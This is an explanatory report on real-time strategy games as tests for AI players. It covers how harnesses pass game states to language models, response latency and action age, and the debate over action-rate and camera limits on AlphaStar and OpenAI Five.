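# Real-time strategy games as tests of language-model agents: what delay, action rate and fog of war do to the results

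## What a real-time strategy game demands and how a language model plays one

A real-time strategy (RTS) game is a video game in which players gather resources, construct buildings and fight one another simultaneously instead of taking turns. The best-known examples are StarCraft (Blizzard Entertainment, 1998) and its successor, StarCraft II. Others include Age of Empires and the open-source Beyond All Reason. Each player views the map from above, commands everything belonging to one side, from miners to tanks, and wins by destroying the other side's base.

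Artificial intelligence researchers have used real-time strategy games as test problems since the early 2000s. They started with hand-written programs, moved on to neural networks that learned by playing, and now also use language models, which are general-purpose systems that read and write text. A language model usually plays through text instead of a mouse. Software sends it a description of the match and passes its written orders back to the game.

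### The first minutes of a match

Each player starts a StarCraft II match with a home base and a dozen workers, according to *AlphaStar* (Choi, 2020), a thesis on DeepMind's program of that name. The workers start mining the nearest minerals, and the player spends the first minerals on a thirteenth worker. More workers bring in minerals faster, but minerals spent on workers can't be spent on soldiers, and players face this trade-off throughout the match. Within about a minute, a worker stops mining to build the first military building. For the Terrans, the human faction among the game's three, this is a barracks, which trains infantry. Players use the term "macro" for running the economy and keeping production going.

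The opponent is meanwhile doing much the same thing out of sight. Players see enemy units only where their own units can see, a rule called fog of war, so they have to send a scout, often a worker. If the scout finds three barracks and no second base, the opponent is probably planning an early attack, and the player should spend the next few hundred minerals on defence. A second base under construction suggests that the opponent has fewer soldiers now but will be richer in five minutes. Players may fake a commitment to one plan or keep the scout from seeing the real one (*Applying supervised and reinforcement learning methods to create neural-network-based agents*, 2021). The scout's information also starts to go out of date as soon as it leaves.

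The game keeps running while players decide what to do. The game engine, the program that works out what happens, advances in small steps called ticks. StarCraft II runs 16 ticks a second at normal speed and 22.4 at fast speed, according to *StarCraft II* (Vinyals, Ewalds and colleagues, 2017), the paper with which DeepMind and Blizzard opened the game to researchers. Tick length varies between games, and in some text games for language models a tick is closer to a round in which every side submits its orders.

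When the first soldiers cross the map and meet the enemy's, the player starts steering single units, which is called micro. The player might pull a wounded marine out of the front line, have six marines fire at the same target, or back up a ramp because units below cannot see onto high ground. *A Survey of Real-Time Strategy Game AI Research and Competition in StarCraft* (Ontañón, Synnaeve and colleagues) reports that the game's community roughly divides good players into those strong at micro, who keep their units alive longer, and those strong at macro, who usually have the larger army. Both tasks need the player's attention, so while the player fights, the barracks at home finishes its last order and stands idle.

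Actions per minute (APM) is the usual measure of a player's workload. Vinyals and colleagues put human play at 30 to 300 APM, rising roughly with skill, with professionals often spiking above 500. Some of those actions are repeated clicks that change nothing, so effective APM (EPM) leaves out repeated and empty commands. Both measures depend on what the interface counts as one action. To send a selected group across the map, a person presses the key for "move", perhaps holds shift to queue the order, and clicks on a destination. The research interface of Vinyals and colleagues combines all three into one action.

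Players also make different kinds of decisions at very different rates. Ontañón and colleagues estimate that a StarCraft player switches strategy about every three minutes, changes what a group of units is doing about every thirty seconds, and corrects an individual unit about once a second. A language model that takes twenty seconds to reply is fast enough to set strategy and barely fast enough to direct groups, but it cannot correct individual units in time unless something else controls them between replies.

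### After chess and Go

Computers beat the world champion at chess in 1997 and at Go in 2016. Between the two, in 2003, Michael Buro of the University of Alberta called for work on RTS games in a short conference paper. *RTS Games and Real–Time AI Research*, a longer version by Buro and Furtak, explains why success at board games had not carried over. In a slow game with nothing hidden, most moves affect the whole board, and a program can outdo human planning by enumerating moves. In an RTS game, a single move, such as one soldier taking one step north, affects almost nothing. A program that searches through such steps has to look extremely far ahead to find anything of interest, and by then the game has changed.

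Buro's list of challenges has six entries:

- Resource management. A player who spends too much on better weapons has too few units when the attack comes.
- Decision making under uncertainty. At the start nobody knows where the enemy's base is or what the enemy intends, and the player has to act on a plausible guess.
- Spatial and temporal reasoning, about what the terrain allows and what has to happen before what.
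- Collaboration. Allies need to time their attacks together, which the computer allies of the day did badly because they did not track what their human partner was up to.
- Opponent modelling and learning. People needed only a couple of games to find a weakness in a program and exploit it; the programs did not learn back.
- Adversarial real-time planning, which means planning above the level of single steps, against an enemy who is planning too, while the clock runs.

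Buro and Furtak's longer version has a separate entry for pathfinding, which game engines now mostly handle for the player. It also illustrates the planning problem with a Warcraft II map where strips of trees seal off the players' starting corners and there is a gold mine in the middle. People soon realise that they have to cut through the trees at once and claim the mine. The computer opponent began chopping only after it had run out of gold, and lost to a siege. None of its individual orders was foolish, but it had failed to plan several minutes ahead for when it would need the mine.

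Choi gives a longer chain of steps from StarCraft II. To punish an opponent who has neglected air defence, a player has to scout, put up a series of buildings, produce a Banshee (a flying raider), research the technology that makes it invisible, and then control it well. A player who misses any step ends up worse off than if they had not tried the plan. This is part of why the game was hard for learning programs, since random experiments almost never complete the whole chain and so almost never provide evidence that it works.

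Buro and Churchill (2012), in *Real-Time Strategy Game Competitions*, say they were drawn to these games because people still easily outplayed machines despite the complexity, which they do not consider a convincing reason to study a game. On one online ladder that Ontañón and colleagues describe, the best StarCraft programs ranked between D and D+, while average amateurs ranked between C+ and B. StarCraft II comes with a scripted opponent, the built-in AI, which many tests of language models use as a benchmark. It has ten levels of difficulty, and the top three cheat by taking extra resources or seeing through the fog. Vinyals and colleagues warn that its rules are narrow and easy to exploit, though a newcomer usually needs several hours of experience with the genre to beat the "Medium" level.

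The table compares StarCraft II with four earlier test beds. Dota 2 is a team game in which each player controls a single hero. The program OpenAI Five beat the game's world champions in 2019, the same year AlphaStar reached StarCraft II's top league.

| Game | Clock | Hidden information | Choices per step | Length of a match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Turns, often with minutes to think | None | About 35 | About 80 moves |
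| Go | Turns | None | About 250 | About 150 moves |
| Atari games | Frames, but the game can wait for the program | Some: the screen does not show the game's full state | Up to 18 | Varies by game |
| Dota 2 | Continuous, 30 frames a second | Fog of war | 8,000 to 80,000 | About 45 minutes |
| StarCraft II | Continuous, 16 or 22.4 ticks a second | Fog of war | About 10^8 or 10^26, depending on the interface | A few minutes to an hour |

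*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) gives the figures for chess, Go and Dota 2, and the Atari row follows Choi's description of a typical research interface. The lower number for StarCraft II is Vinyals and colleagues' estimate for a player who points and clicks. The higher comes from *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues), which describes AlphaStar, a program that chose in one step what to do, which subset of its units should do it, where, and when to observe the game next. Ontañón and colleagues use another method for the original StarCraft, allowing about ten possible orders for each of 50 to 200 units, which gives between 10^50 and 10^200 combinations in a single frame. A 25-minute match at 24 frames a second has 36,000 frames. If the size of a game is the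 number of choices raised to the power of its length, chess comes to 35^80, or roughly 10^123, and StarCraft, even at the low end, comes to 10^1,800,000.

The figure of 10^50 options is hard to interpret, because nearly all of those combinations differ in ways that could not matter to the result, and the count depends at least as much on the interface as on the game. A language model that can write "move these nine soldiers there" never faces that many options, and the ones it has depend on the software that connects it to the match.

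### One pass through the harness

That software is the harness: the code that turns the state of the game into input for the model and the model's answer into game commands. Kim, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *RTSGameBench*, a set of tests built on Beyond All Reason that still sorts its small scenarios by Buro's list, write the cycle down in three lines:

oₜ = (vₜ, W(sₜ))

aₜ = π(oₜ | K)

sₜ₊₁ ← Env(sₜ, aₜ)

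Here sₜ is the true state of the game at step t. The harness produces images of it, vₜ, and a written summary, W(sₜ), which together make up the observation oₜ. The model, π, takes the observation and fixed background knowledge K, such as the list of available units, and produces an action aₜ. The engine, Env, applies the action and moves the game to its next state, and the cycle repeats.

In *TextCraft*, Artiles, Sinha and colleagues (2026) print a complete example of a plain-text observation from a small strategy game they designed, played on a 32-by-32 grid. The player is Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, at tick 100 of a two-against-two match. The player has 17 resources and an income of about zero, because the field under its only mine holds 0 of its original 800. The cheapest unit costs 25, so the player can no longer buy anything. It still has eleven workers and nine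 soldiers, and the text lists each one's identifying code, position, health and current order. The text also lists the other players' units in view, followed by a "memory" of units that have dropped out of view, with the tick when each was last seen. One entry, twenty ticks old, places a worker at square (25, 5). A map drawn in typed characters marks unexplored squares, 49% of the total, with question marks.

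The model's answer also has a fixed form. One tick earlier, Haiku had replied in JSON, a text format with labelled fields that a program can read. The reply contained one order and one message. The order gave the action "move", the codes of the nine soldiers and the target square (19, 12), and the message proposed a joint assault to the model's ally. At tick 100, all nine soldiers are listed as moving to (19, 12). The engine finds their paths, and the order stands until they arrive or the model replaces it.

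Information is hidden in the first step of this loop, when the harness turns the state sₜ into the observation oₜ. The harness removes whatever the player's units cannot see. It may also drop, compress or rearrange things that a human player would have on the screen, and the model cannot see anything the observation leaves out. The harness can also add information, such as TextCraft's memory of old sightings, which the model would otherwise have to keep itself, or an alert that an enemy scout has come into view.

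Response latency is the time from sending the observation to receiving the answer. In TextCraft it has no effect on the result, and Kim and colleagues likewise stop the game while the model thinks (a paused clock). Other tests let the game run on (a live clock), and the third line of the loop then no longer holds, because the model works out aₜ from the state at step t but the action takes effect in a later state it has not seen. At StarCraft II's fast speed, ten seconds of thought amount to 224 ticks, and the units do not freeze in the meantime. In the live tests of *The World Won't Wait* (2026), the previous command stays in force while an answer is pending. In the paper's example, Mario may keep moving toward an enemy while the model considers whether to jump. The action age is the time from an observation to when the resulting action takes effect. It is at least as long as the response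 latency, and longer if the order then has to queue.

A system can limit actions by capping how often it queries the model or how fast the model's commands reach the game. The StarCraft II system in *JEV-Star* (2026) asks its action-choosing model for a decision at most once a second. AlphaStar instead used a monitoring layer that held back commands above a set rate. Kim and colleagues set a much tighter limit than either, consulting the model only once per minute of game time in full matches, though one reply may hold plans for several groups of units. The real-time harness in *Beyond Scaling* (2026) similarly packs several commands into one message. The number of replies therefore doesn't determine the number of orders.

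Scripted help comes last, after the model gives an order and before the units act. Units in Beyond All Reason choose their own targets and routes, so one command to move a group expands into many small actions that the model never wrote. In OpenAI Five, hand-written rules decided the order in which heroes bought their equipment. How much of the fighting a harness or an engine handles varies enormously between tests, so two models with the same win rate may have done very different shares of the work.

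### What a defeat leaves open

A single win rate shows none of this. In *Brood War Bench*, Swerdlow had models play the original StarCraft against one another on a live clock and found none that got beyond a beginner's level. In one match, Grok 4.6, on a high reasoning setting, issued six batches of commands in 43 minutes and produced no fighting units. The log contains only 11,138 tokens of reasoning (a token is a word or a piece of one), which would take less than four minutes to generate at fifty tokens a second, an assumed but unremarkable speed. If the log is complete, slow thinking cannot account for the other 39 minutes. Swerdlow thought Grok's games looked less like bad strategy than like a failure to keep observing and acting.

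TextCraft is a useful contrast because response time cannot decide its matches and its designers tested how well the models read the game. Nine models answered questions about real observations, and all nine got at least 96% right. In the tournament, the best of them won 96 of its 100 games and Haiku won 4. Misreading the text or answering late is unlikely to explain so large a gap. Haiku's record isn't clear evidence of bad strategy either, because Artiles and colleagues found a pattern of frequent failed orders and a late army in 92 of its games. In a game that runs in real time, with a harness that shows less and a cap on commands, a model could also lose because it saw too little, answered too late or gave too few orders.

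## Human-speed limits on AlphaStar and OpenAI Five

Before language models, researchers had the opposite worry, that a program could win by seeing more than a person can and giving orders faster than anyone can click. Such a win would reveal little about its planning. For years, scripted StarCraft programs had issued thousands or tens of thousands of actions a minute without beating a professional. AlphaStar and OpenAI Five, which learned by playing, did beat professionals. Their developers had limited how fast they could act, and much of the argument that followed was about whether those limits were tight enough.

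### The matches against TLO and MaNa

In December 2018, AlphaStar played five games against each of two professionals, Dario "TLO" Wünsch and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, and won all ten. DeepMind kept the results secret until a broadcast on 24 January 2019. AlphaStar could play only one of the game's three factions, the Protoss, against Protoss opponents on a single map. TLO normally plays another faction, the Zerg, but according to DeepMind's announcement, MaNa was one of the ten strongest Protoss players in the world.

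AlphaStar is a neural network that takes in a list of units and their properties and outputs commands. It first learned to imitate recorded human games and then trained in a league against other versions of itself. In simple self-play, a program plays only its latest version and can cycle through strategies without improving, like a rock-paper-scissors player who switches from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock. The league kept old versions as opponents, so new ones had to keep beating them. For the final 2019 version, DeepMind also trained "exploiters" to find weaknesses in the main players rather than to beat everyone. That league ran for 44 days and produced almost 900 players.

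In the ten December games, AlphaStar received a list of units straight from the game engine, so it could see everything on the map at once except what fog of war hid. A person sees about one screenful plus a small overview map, and has to move the camera to look elsewhere. Irpan (2019) describes a game in which MaNa sent in Dark Templars, invisible soldiers that a person can spot only by a faint shimmer. AlphaStar began building detectors the instant they came into range, because its list included each one's type and position. DeepMind pointed out that AlphaStar shifted its attention between parts of the map about 30 times a minute, much like TLO and MaNa, but this didn't limit how much of the map it could see.

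AlphaStar's speed caused more of an uproar than its camera did. DeepMind had capped it at 600 APM over any five seconds, 400 over fifteen seconds and 300 over a minute, as Irpan recounts, and had consulted professionals about the numbers. Viewers still saw the game's counter show bursts of 900 and even 1,500 APM. These bursts could occur within the cap, because it applied to AlphaStar's own commands, and StarCraft II's counter can register one command as several actions. The windows were also long. A limit of 600 APM over five seconds allows 50 commands, and AlphaStar could give all 50 in the first second without breaking that limit.

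AlphaStar used its bursts of rapid actions mostly to control Stalkers, walking machines that can teleport a short distance. A fast enough player can teleport each damaged Stalker out of danger just before it dies and bring it back a moment later. Immortals, a heavier unit, normally beat Stalkers, but in the fourth game against MaNa, AlphaStar's Stalkers gradually destroyed all of his Immortals.

DeepMind had published a chart of actions per minute (APM) in the matches, with averages of 277 for AlphaStar, 390 for MaNa and 678 for TLO. Five days after the broadcast, it added a note to the chart explaining that TLO's average was so high because he used rapid-fire hot-keys and repeatedly added units to groups and removed them. The note also said that AlphaStar's bursts of effective APM were sometimes higher than either human player's.

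Irpan thinks people were angry because DeepMind had led them to expect a program limited to what humans can do. He argues that nobody would have minded if AlphaStar had openly used thousands of actions per minute throughout. He also warns against dismissing the result as pure speed, since older programs with far higher action rates had never come near professional level. Knowing when to advance or retreat is also a decision, even if AlphaStar makes it in a fraction of a second.

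On the day of the broadcast, MaNa played a live game against an AlphaStar prototype that had to move a camera, and won. Korzekwa (2019), in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, an analysis for the research group AI Impacts, considers three explanations: the camera was hard to manage, the prototype had trained for only seven days, or AlphaStar had always had exploitable flaws and MaNa had found one. The short training could matter a great deal, because the agents that beat TLO had trained for about as long and lost 94% of their league games against the later agents that beat MaNa. But MaNa won by harassing AlphaStar's base in a way it never learned to answer, which doesn't look like a camera problem.

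### What the action counter misses

In the second game against MaNa, AlphaStar had a lower average APM (180 against 270) and a lower five-second peak (495 against 615). Korzekwa checked the replay to see what the players were doing at those peaks. MaNa reached his early in the game, while switching back and forth between two groups of units without giving either an order. AlphaStar reached its peak in the battle that probably decided the game, while focusing fire on the weakest enemies, lifting others off the ground with a special ability, steering its own units around dangerous spots and keeping production going at home.

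Korzekwa examined 15 tournament replays of players known for their speed to find out how fast people act in combat. Outside combat, they often reached 550 to 600 actions per minute (APM) for five seconds. In combat they usually peaked at 200 to 350 APM, and Korzekwa found no clear case above about 450 after allowing for stray clicks and orders to buildings. One player won with a combat peak of 215. AlphaStar's smallest peak in a win over MaNa was just under 500, and in 14 cases it averaged over 400 APM for five seconds of fighting, with no stray clicks.

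Effective APM would exclude MaNa's rapid switching between groups, but it still counts an easy command the same as a hard one. Korzekwa gives the example of ten seconds in which Serral, then one of the world's best players, played at 600 APM. About a third of those actions came from holding down a key to turn larvae into soldiers. A human needs a precise click to pick one wounded Stalker out of a crowd, whereas AlphaStar didn't use a mouse and so couldn't misclick.

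Korzekwa concludes that AlphaStar probably won through speed, but admits that this is hard to prove. He judged by eye which moments counted as combat, and the replay software could be off by a few seconds. These errors probably don't matter much, because the gap in combat speed is so large. Replays can't show whether a slower AlphaStar would have lost, which is the harder question. In its announcement, DeepMind had drawn the opposite conclusion from its camera prototype, which rated almost as highly on an internal leaderboard as a version that saw the whole map. That is decent evidence about the camera but not about the bursts of fast actions, because DeepMind had not compared versions with different action limits.

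According to Boing Boing, one critic, Aleksi Pietikäinen, theorized that the limits were so loose because AlphaStar had picked up pointless repeated clicking from the human games it imitated. DeepMind then had to allow more actions so that AlphaStar could do anything useful between those clicks, and AlphaStar used the extra actions to play at superhuman speed in battle. The theory is plausible, but later results count against it. When DeepMind tightened the limit and stopped counting duplicate actions, a version trained only on human games lost no strength.

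### The rules of October 2019

For the next version of AlphaStar, DeepMind worked out new conditions with professional players and employees of Blizzard, the game's maker. Vinyals and colleagues, who describe that version in *Nature*, say there is no generally accepted definition of a fair real-time match between a person and a computer. But their rules are exact, and the table compares them with the conditions of the December games.

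| | December 2018 | October 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Action limit | 600 APM over 5 seconds, 400 over 15, 300 over 60 | 22 non-duplicate commands in any 5 seconds |
| Delay | 350 ms on average between observation and action | About 110 ms between observation and action, and on average 370 ms between observations |
| View | Whole map, except what fog of war hides | Camera view plus overview map |
| Factions and maps | Protoss against Protoss, one map | All three factions, four maps |

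DeepMind counts choosing units, an action and a target as one command. The game's counter can register that command as up to three actions, according to DeepMind's October announcement. Moving the camera also uses a command but doesn't add to APM. A rate of 22 commands in five seconds is therefore 264 a minute by DeepMind's count and could be as high as 792 APM by the game's. This conversion is only approximate, since the game recorded one AlphaStar maximum of 823 APM.

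AlphaStar's reaction delay had two parts. After it observed the game, its action took about 110 milliseconds to take effect, including network lag and computing time. AlphaStar also decided in advance when to look again, on average 370 milliseconds later but sometimes several seconds, and it couldn't respond to new events until then. If an event happens at a random moment, the wait for the next look averages at least half of 370 milliseconds, so the full reaction time averages roughly 300 milliseconds or more. However, events in StarCraft don't happen at random, and AlphaStar could look more often when it expected a fight.

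The camera rule hid some information about enemy units outside the current view and let AlphaStar place buildings only within that view. AlphaStar could still select any set of its units anywhere on the map, which people can do only clumsily with prepared groups, and it could aim more precisely outside the camera view than a person can. Vinyals and colleagues say it rarely used these advantages because it had learned its habits from people. TLO, who approved the conditions, said AlphaStar no longer felt superhuman and sometimes missed things when attacked in several places at once. He also co-wrote the paper, so his approval is expert but not independent.

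DeepMind then entered AlphaStar anonymously on the European ladder, the public system that matches players of similar strength. The final version played 30 games with each faction. It won 25 with Protoss, 18 with Terran and 18 with Zerg, earning ratings of 6,275, 6,048 and 5,835. All three ratings were at the level of Grandmaster, the ladder's top league, and placed AlphaStar above 99.8% of about 90,000 ranked players. TLO's rating was around 6,330, so AlphaStar was roughly at the level of a professional but not better than all of them. DeepMind had earlier estimated ratings near 7,000 for the unrestricted agents, but it used an internal leaderboard with one faction on one map, so the difference doesn't measure the effect of the new limits.

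Like the December matches, the ladder games gave most opponents little chance to study AlphaStar. Most ladder opponents didn't know they were playing it, and Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that their test didn't measure how easily people could exploit it in repeated games. In replays that players attributed to AlphaStar, Korzekwa saw it block itself into its own base with buildings and persist with tactics that were clearly failing. He also found that its peak rate had fallen to about 380 APM and that the peaks did not occur in combat.

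Effective APM from the ladder games shows how much the peaks had changed relative to people's:

| Faction | Player | Average EPM | 99.9th percentile | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terran | AlphaStar | 183 | 487 | 571 |
| Terran | Humans | 174 | 671 | 873 |
| Protoss | AlphaStar | 187 | 503 | 587 |
| Protoss | Humans | 165 | 739 | 1,814 |
| Zerg | AlphaStar | 211 | 655 | 823 |
| Zerg | Humans | 205 | 1,259 | 4,166 |

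On average, AlphaStar took slightly more actions per minute than people, but its peaks were well below theirs. The human peaks need the same caution as in the earlier matches, because a rate of 4,166 actions per minute can't represent that many careful decisions. The largest numbers probably come from Zerg players holding down a key to produce many soldiers at once from larvae. The table therefore shows that DeepMind removed the extreme bursts of actions, but it can't establish that AlphaStar fought at human speed.

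### More actions, weaker play

Vinyals and colleagues also trained versions of AlphaStar under different action limits, an experiment missing from the January debate. To save computing time, they used one map, one faction and a smaller league. They measured strength in Elo, a rating system in which the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other, and estimated each rating from 11,000 games. On this scale, a player that never acts is rated 0 and the game's built-in "Elite" AI is rated 603.

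| Action limit, compared with the standard one | Commands per minute, at most | Elo |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | About 26 | 1,145 |
| 25% | 66 | 1,419 |
| 50% | 132 | 1,536 |
| 100% | 264 | 1,540 |
| 200% | 528 | 1,411 |
| No limit | Unlimited | 1,392 |

Cutting the limit to a quarter cost 121 points, and cutting it to a tenth cost 395. Halving it made practically no difference. Even the version with 26 commands a minute was far stronger than the Elite opponent, so most of AlphaStar's advantage over a scripted program came from choosing good commands and not from giving many. (A language model that needs twenty seconds per reply gets only three decisions a minute.)

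AlphaStar scored 129 points lower when its action limit was doubled and 148 points lower when the limit was removed. The second drop is a little less than the 185-point gap between the game's "Very Easy" and Elite opponents. These results are surprising because a player can always leave the extra actions unused. Vinyals and colleagues suggest that the faster versions spent their training refining their control of units in battle instead of learning a wide range of strategies. An interviewee in Rock Paper Shotgun's *We spoke to Google about their AI that can play at StarCraft* likewise said that AlphaStar often relied on a single type of unit and one perfectly executed attack before the restrictions, and played more varied games afterwards.

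This explanation fits the results, but the experiment didn't test it directly. All versions had the same amount of training, and the faster ones might have caught up with more training. It also matters that each version trained under its own limit. In a separate test, DeepMind took the version that had only imitated human games and played it, unchanged, against itself under various limits. The standard limit did not affect its win rate. The limit therefore seems to matter mainly by changing what the program learns, so a cap added to a finished program might have quite a different effect.

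Learning from human games made a larger difference than any of these. In the same simplified setting, a version that learned without any human games reached only 149 points and couldn't reliably beat even the Very Easy opponent. If speed had been enough to win, a program practising alone should have found some fast, simple attack.

To test the effect of the camera, Vinyals and colleagues compared two versions of AlphaStar that had only imitated human games. The version with a camera beat the Elite built-in AI in 87% of games, and the version that saw the whole map won 96%, so the camera roughly tripled the share of games not won. A scripted opponent is a poor test of this handicap, because it doesn't attack in three places at once to overload the other player's attention, as a professional would. On the other hand, the January prototype had nearly closed the gap after a week of further training,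 so the imitation-only comparison may overstate how much the camera weakens a fully trained program.

### OpenAI Five's reaction time

Each Dota 2 player controls one hero, so there is much less to click on than in StarCraft, and responding quickly to a single event matters more. Berner and colleagues call reaction time the key measure of dexterity in Dota 2 and actions per minute (APM) its counterpart in StarCraft.

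OpenAI Five used five copies of one neural network, one for each hero on the team. It trained for ten months by playing against itself, without recorded human games to imitate. After it beat the world champions, Team OG, 2–0, OpenAI let the public play against it for four days. The program won 99.4% of 7,257 games, though opponents abandoned 3,140 of them. The matches allowed only 17 of the game's 117 heroes.

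OpenAI Five made a decision every fourth frame, or 7.5 times a second at Dota 2's 30 frames a second. The game ran for four more frames while the network computed, and then the chosen action took effect. OpenAI Five could therefore respond to an event in five frames if it happened just before an observation, but needed eight if it happened just after one. That is 167 to 267 milliseconds, with an average of 217. Berner and colleagues chose this arrangement partly to bring the program's reaction time closer to a human's, and partly so that the game and the network could run at the same time.

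OpenAI's program was much faster at first, with an average reaction time of 82.5 milliseconds by co-founder Greg Brockman's calculation in June 2018, quoted in The Register's *What does it take for an OpenAI bot to best Dota 2* (2018). The later figure is close to the 250 milliseconds that people take to respond to a visual signal in a laboratory, but Berner and colleagues concede that a person playing Dota probably takes longer. Players have to notice an event and work out what it means, whereas people in a laboratory test already know what they are waiting for.

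OpenAI Five also received all the available information at every step, while a person has to click around the map to see it, so the same average reaction time helped OpenAI Five more than it would help a person. Irpan describes an exhibition match at which OpenAI said the reaction time was 250 milliseconds. A human player chose Axe, a hero who teleports into a group of enemies and then forces them to attack him. Every time Axe arrived, OpenAI Five disabled him with a spell before he could act. A good player who expects the attack might manage this now and then, but not every time and in the middle of a battle.

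Earlier work on the fighting game Super Smash Bros. Melee had shown how much a program can depend on fast reactions. *At Human Speed* (Firoiu, Ju and Tenenbaum, 2018) imposed a human-length reaction delay and found that standard learning methods quickly lost strength. The researchers then added a second network that predicted the current game state from the delayed observation, and the combined system was competitive with professional players. A program can thus compensate for some delay by learning to predict, at least in a game where most of the relevant action is a fraction of a second away.

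### What would make a match fair

Canaan, Salge and colleagues (2019), in *Leveling the Playing Field*, divide fairness between people and programs into six dimensions: the input each side gets, its means of acting, how long it has practised, what it was told about the game, its computing power, and what it knows about the wider world. AlphaStar's camera and action limit deal with parts of the first two. Nobody tried to equalise practice, and some of the agents in the December matches had played the equivalent of 200 years of StarCraft.

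Fairness may not be the right aim for a speed limit, which can also serve as an experimental control. Korzekwa argues along these lines that everyone already knows computers are fast, so the interesting question is whether they make better decisions. On this view, the limit can be stricter than a human's. If a program wins while slower than its opponent, something other than speed must explain the win, and researchers don't have to settle exactly how fast people are.

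Vinyals and colleagues add that StarCraft's designers balanced it for human players. Immortals are supposed to beat Stalkers, but they don't when the Stalkers are controlled perfectly. Choi makes a similar point about chess, which is a different problem with unlimited time than with a microsecond per move. The rules are the same, but a player with a microsecond can use only what they have already learned through practice. Anyone who says that a program is better at chess or StarCraft therefore has to specify the speed of play.

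A former semi-professional player named Mathias rejected the whole debate in a comment on *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*. He argues that StarCraft is a test of fast thinking. Professionals can physically click as fast as AlphaStar did, he says, and he cites MaNa's pointless flicking between groups as proof. They click more slowly in battle because they can't work out the right orders quickly enough. Amateurs lose to professionals for the same reason, and nobody calls that unfair. He also doubts that any set of restrictions would end the complaints, since people could next object to the precision of the program's clicks, and then to its vision.

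The commenter is right that physical speed and thinking speed are hard to separate in a battle, where almost every click is also a decision. But MaNa's flicking is weaker evidence than he suggests, because alternating between two keys is much easier than clicking on one small moving unit after another, even for someone who already knows which units to click. Other commenters on the same article replied that AlphaStar was so fast that it hadn't needed to learn the rest of the game. It rarely scouted, and it didn't switch to new kinds of units when it needed to. In the live game MaNa won, it chased a flying transport with three aircraft that cannot shoot at flying targets, when a single fighter would have solved the problem. The experiment with different action limits gives this reply some support, since the faster versions turned out weaker.

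Another proposal from the same discussion would replace the APM cap with a signal delay of 400 to 500 milliseconds. A program that receives game information half a second late gains little from very fast or precise clicks, because the target has moved, so it has to anticipate the opponent. The designers would also set one number instead of separate rules for bursts, averages and accuracy.

Even with an average delay of 350 milliseconds, AlphaStar outfought MaNa in December 2018. An average is a weaker restriction than a minimum because AlphaStar could look more often during a fight. A fixed half-second delay might have worked better, but it would not have stopped AlphaStar from watching three battles at once or from sending fifty orders in a second after a good prediction. A delay and an action limit restrict different things, and nobody seems to have compared their effects on the same program.

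### Specialised systems since 2019

Apart from programs written by language models, later StarCraft systems have mostly tried to do what AlphaStar did with less computing power. *SCC* (2021) describes StarCraft Commander, which trained with about a tenth of the computation, beat Grandmaster players in test matches and defeated top professionals at a live event. *Pluto*, released in a test version in 2026, plays the original StarCraft with a single network trained through self-play. It can play all three factions and runs on an ordinary gaming graphics card. Its play is not scripted, although it chooses openings based on what has worked against the same opponent before. It makes one decision every six frames, or about four per second of game time, and its documentation lists no action limit. The documentation also gives no match results, so Pluto's strength against people or AlphaStar's successors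 is unknown.

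## What happens in the game while a model is thinking

AlphaStar's commands took effect about 110 milliseconds after it observed the game. GPT-6.1-sol, a language model from OpenAI, took 19 seconds on average to answer in the live tests of *The World Won't Wait*. If the game keeps running during that time, the model's answer is based on a position that has since changed.

### Response latency and action age

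*The World Won't Wait* calculates response latency (L) and action age (A) from three times for each request i: when the observation is made (tᵢᵒ), when the response arrives (tᵢʳ) and when the action takes effect (tᵢᵃ).

Lᵢ = tᵢʳ − tᵢᵒ

Aᵢ = tᵢᵃ − tᵢᵒ

In one of the paper's examples, a game of Snake, the snake moves one square per tick and a tick lasts 667 milliseconds. At tick 201, the harness sent the model a position in which turning left was safe. The model chose LEFT but took 824 milliseconds to respond, and by then the snake had moved down another square. From there, the same turn led into a decoy, a fake piece of food that kills the snake, and the snake died at tick 203.

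Suppose the observation came at the start of a tick, so the next two ticks fell 667 and 1,333 milliseconds later. The response latency was 824 milliseconds, so the action missed the first of these ticks and took effect at the second, when its action age was 1,333 milliseconds. The snake would have survived if the response had arrived 160 milliseconds sooner, in time for the first tick. Arriving 500 milliseconds later would have made no difference, because the action would still have taken effect at the second. StarCraft II's ticks last only about 45 milliseconds, so a language model playing it loses very little time waiting for the next one.

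### Where the seconds go

Most harnesses run on one computer and send their requests to a model in a provider's data centre. The observation travels over the network and may wait in a queue behind other customers' requests. The model reads the whole prompt, which includes the rules as well as the observation, and then writes its answer one token at a time. The answer travels back, and the harness turns it into commands. Roughly:

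action age = network + queue + reading the prompt + (tokens written × time per token) + wait for the next tick

A model that reasons at length spends most of the total time writing. Wen, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments*, measured 0.0473 seconds per token on DeepSeek's official service. At that speed, 19 seconds allows only about 400 tokens, or a few paragraphs. Reading is much faster because a model can process the tokens of a prompt together, whereas each token it writes depends on the one before. *Avalon-M1* (2026), a paper on teams of AI agents, calculates from token counts that reading takes about 4% of the total time on one benchmark.

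The proportions differ for decision models, which score a fixed list of choices. *The World Won't Wait* reports no output tokens for most of them, so reading the prompt must account for much of their response time.

The model determines how many tokens it writes, although the user can change this by adjusting the reasoning effort. The harness determines how long the prompt is and how many calls go into one decision. In the StarCraft II test of *Orak* (2025), a benchmark of twelve video games, the default harness has the model reflect on the last step, plan the next one and choose an action, one after another. The slowest of three models needed 99.2 seconds per step. Network and queueing delays depend on the provider. The time per token depends on both the model and the provider, since larger models are slower on the same chip and better chips make any model faster.

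*The World Won't Wait* reports average response times for two versions of a decision model called StartLux. The version with 4 billion parameters took 0.28 seconds and the one with 27 billion took 0.82. Both ran on the same type of graphics card, so the difference comes from the model and not the host.

The effect of the host is harder to see because the published times include network time and don't separate the stages, but their spread gives some evidence of it. In Snake, Clef 27B, which ran on the researchers' own hardware, had a median response time of 0.58 seconds, and one response in twenty took more than 0.63 seconds. Alibaba Cloud's decision-model-preview had a slightly lower median of 0.53 seconds, but one response in twenty took more than 6.5 seconds. A decision model doesn't write a longer chain of reasoning when a turn is hard, so these slow responses probably came from the queue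 or the network.

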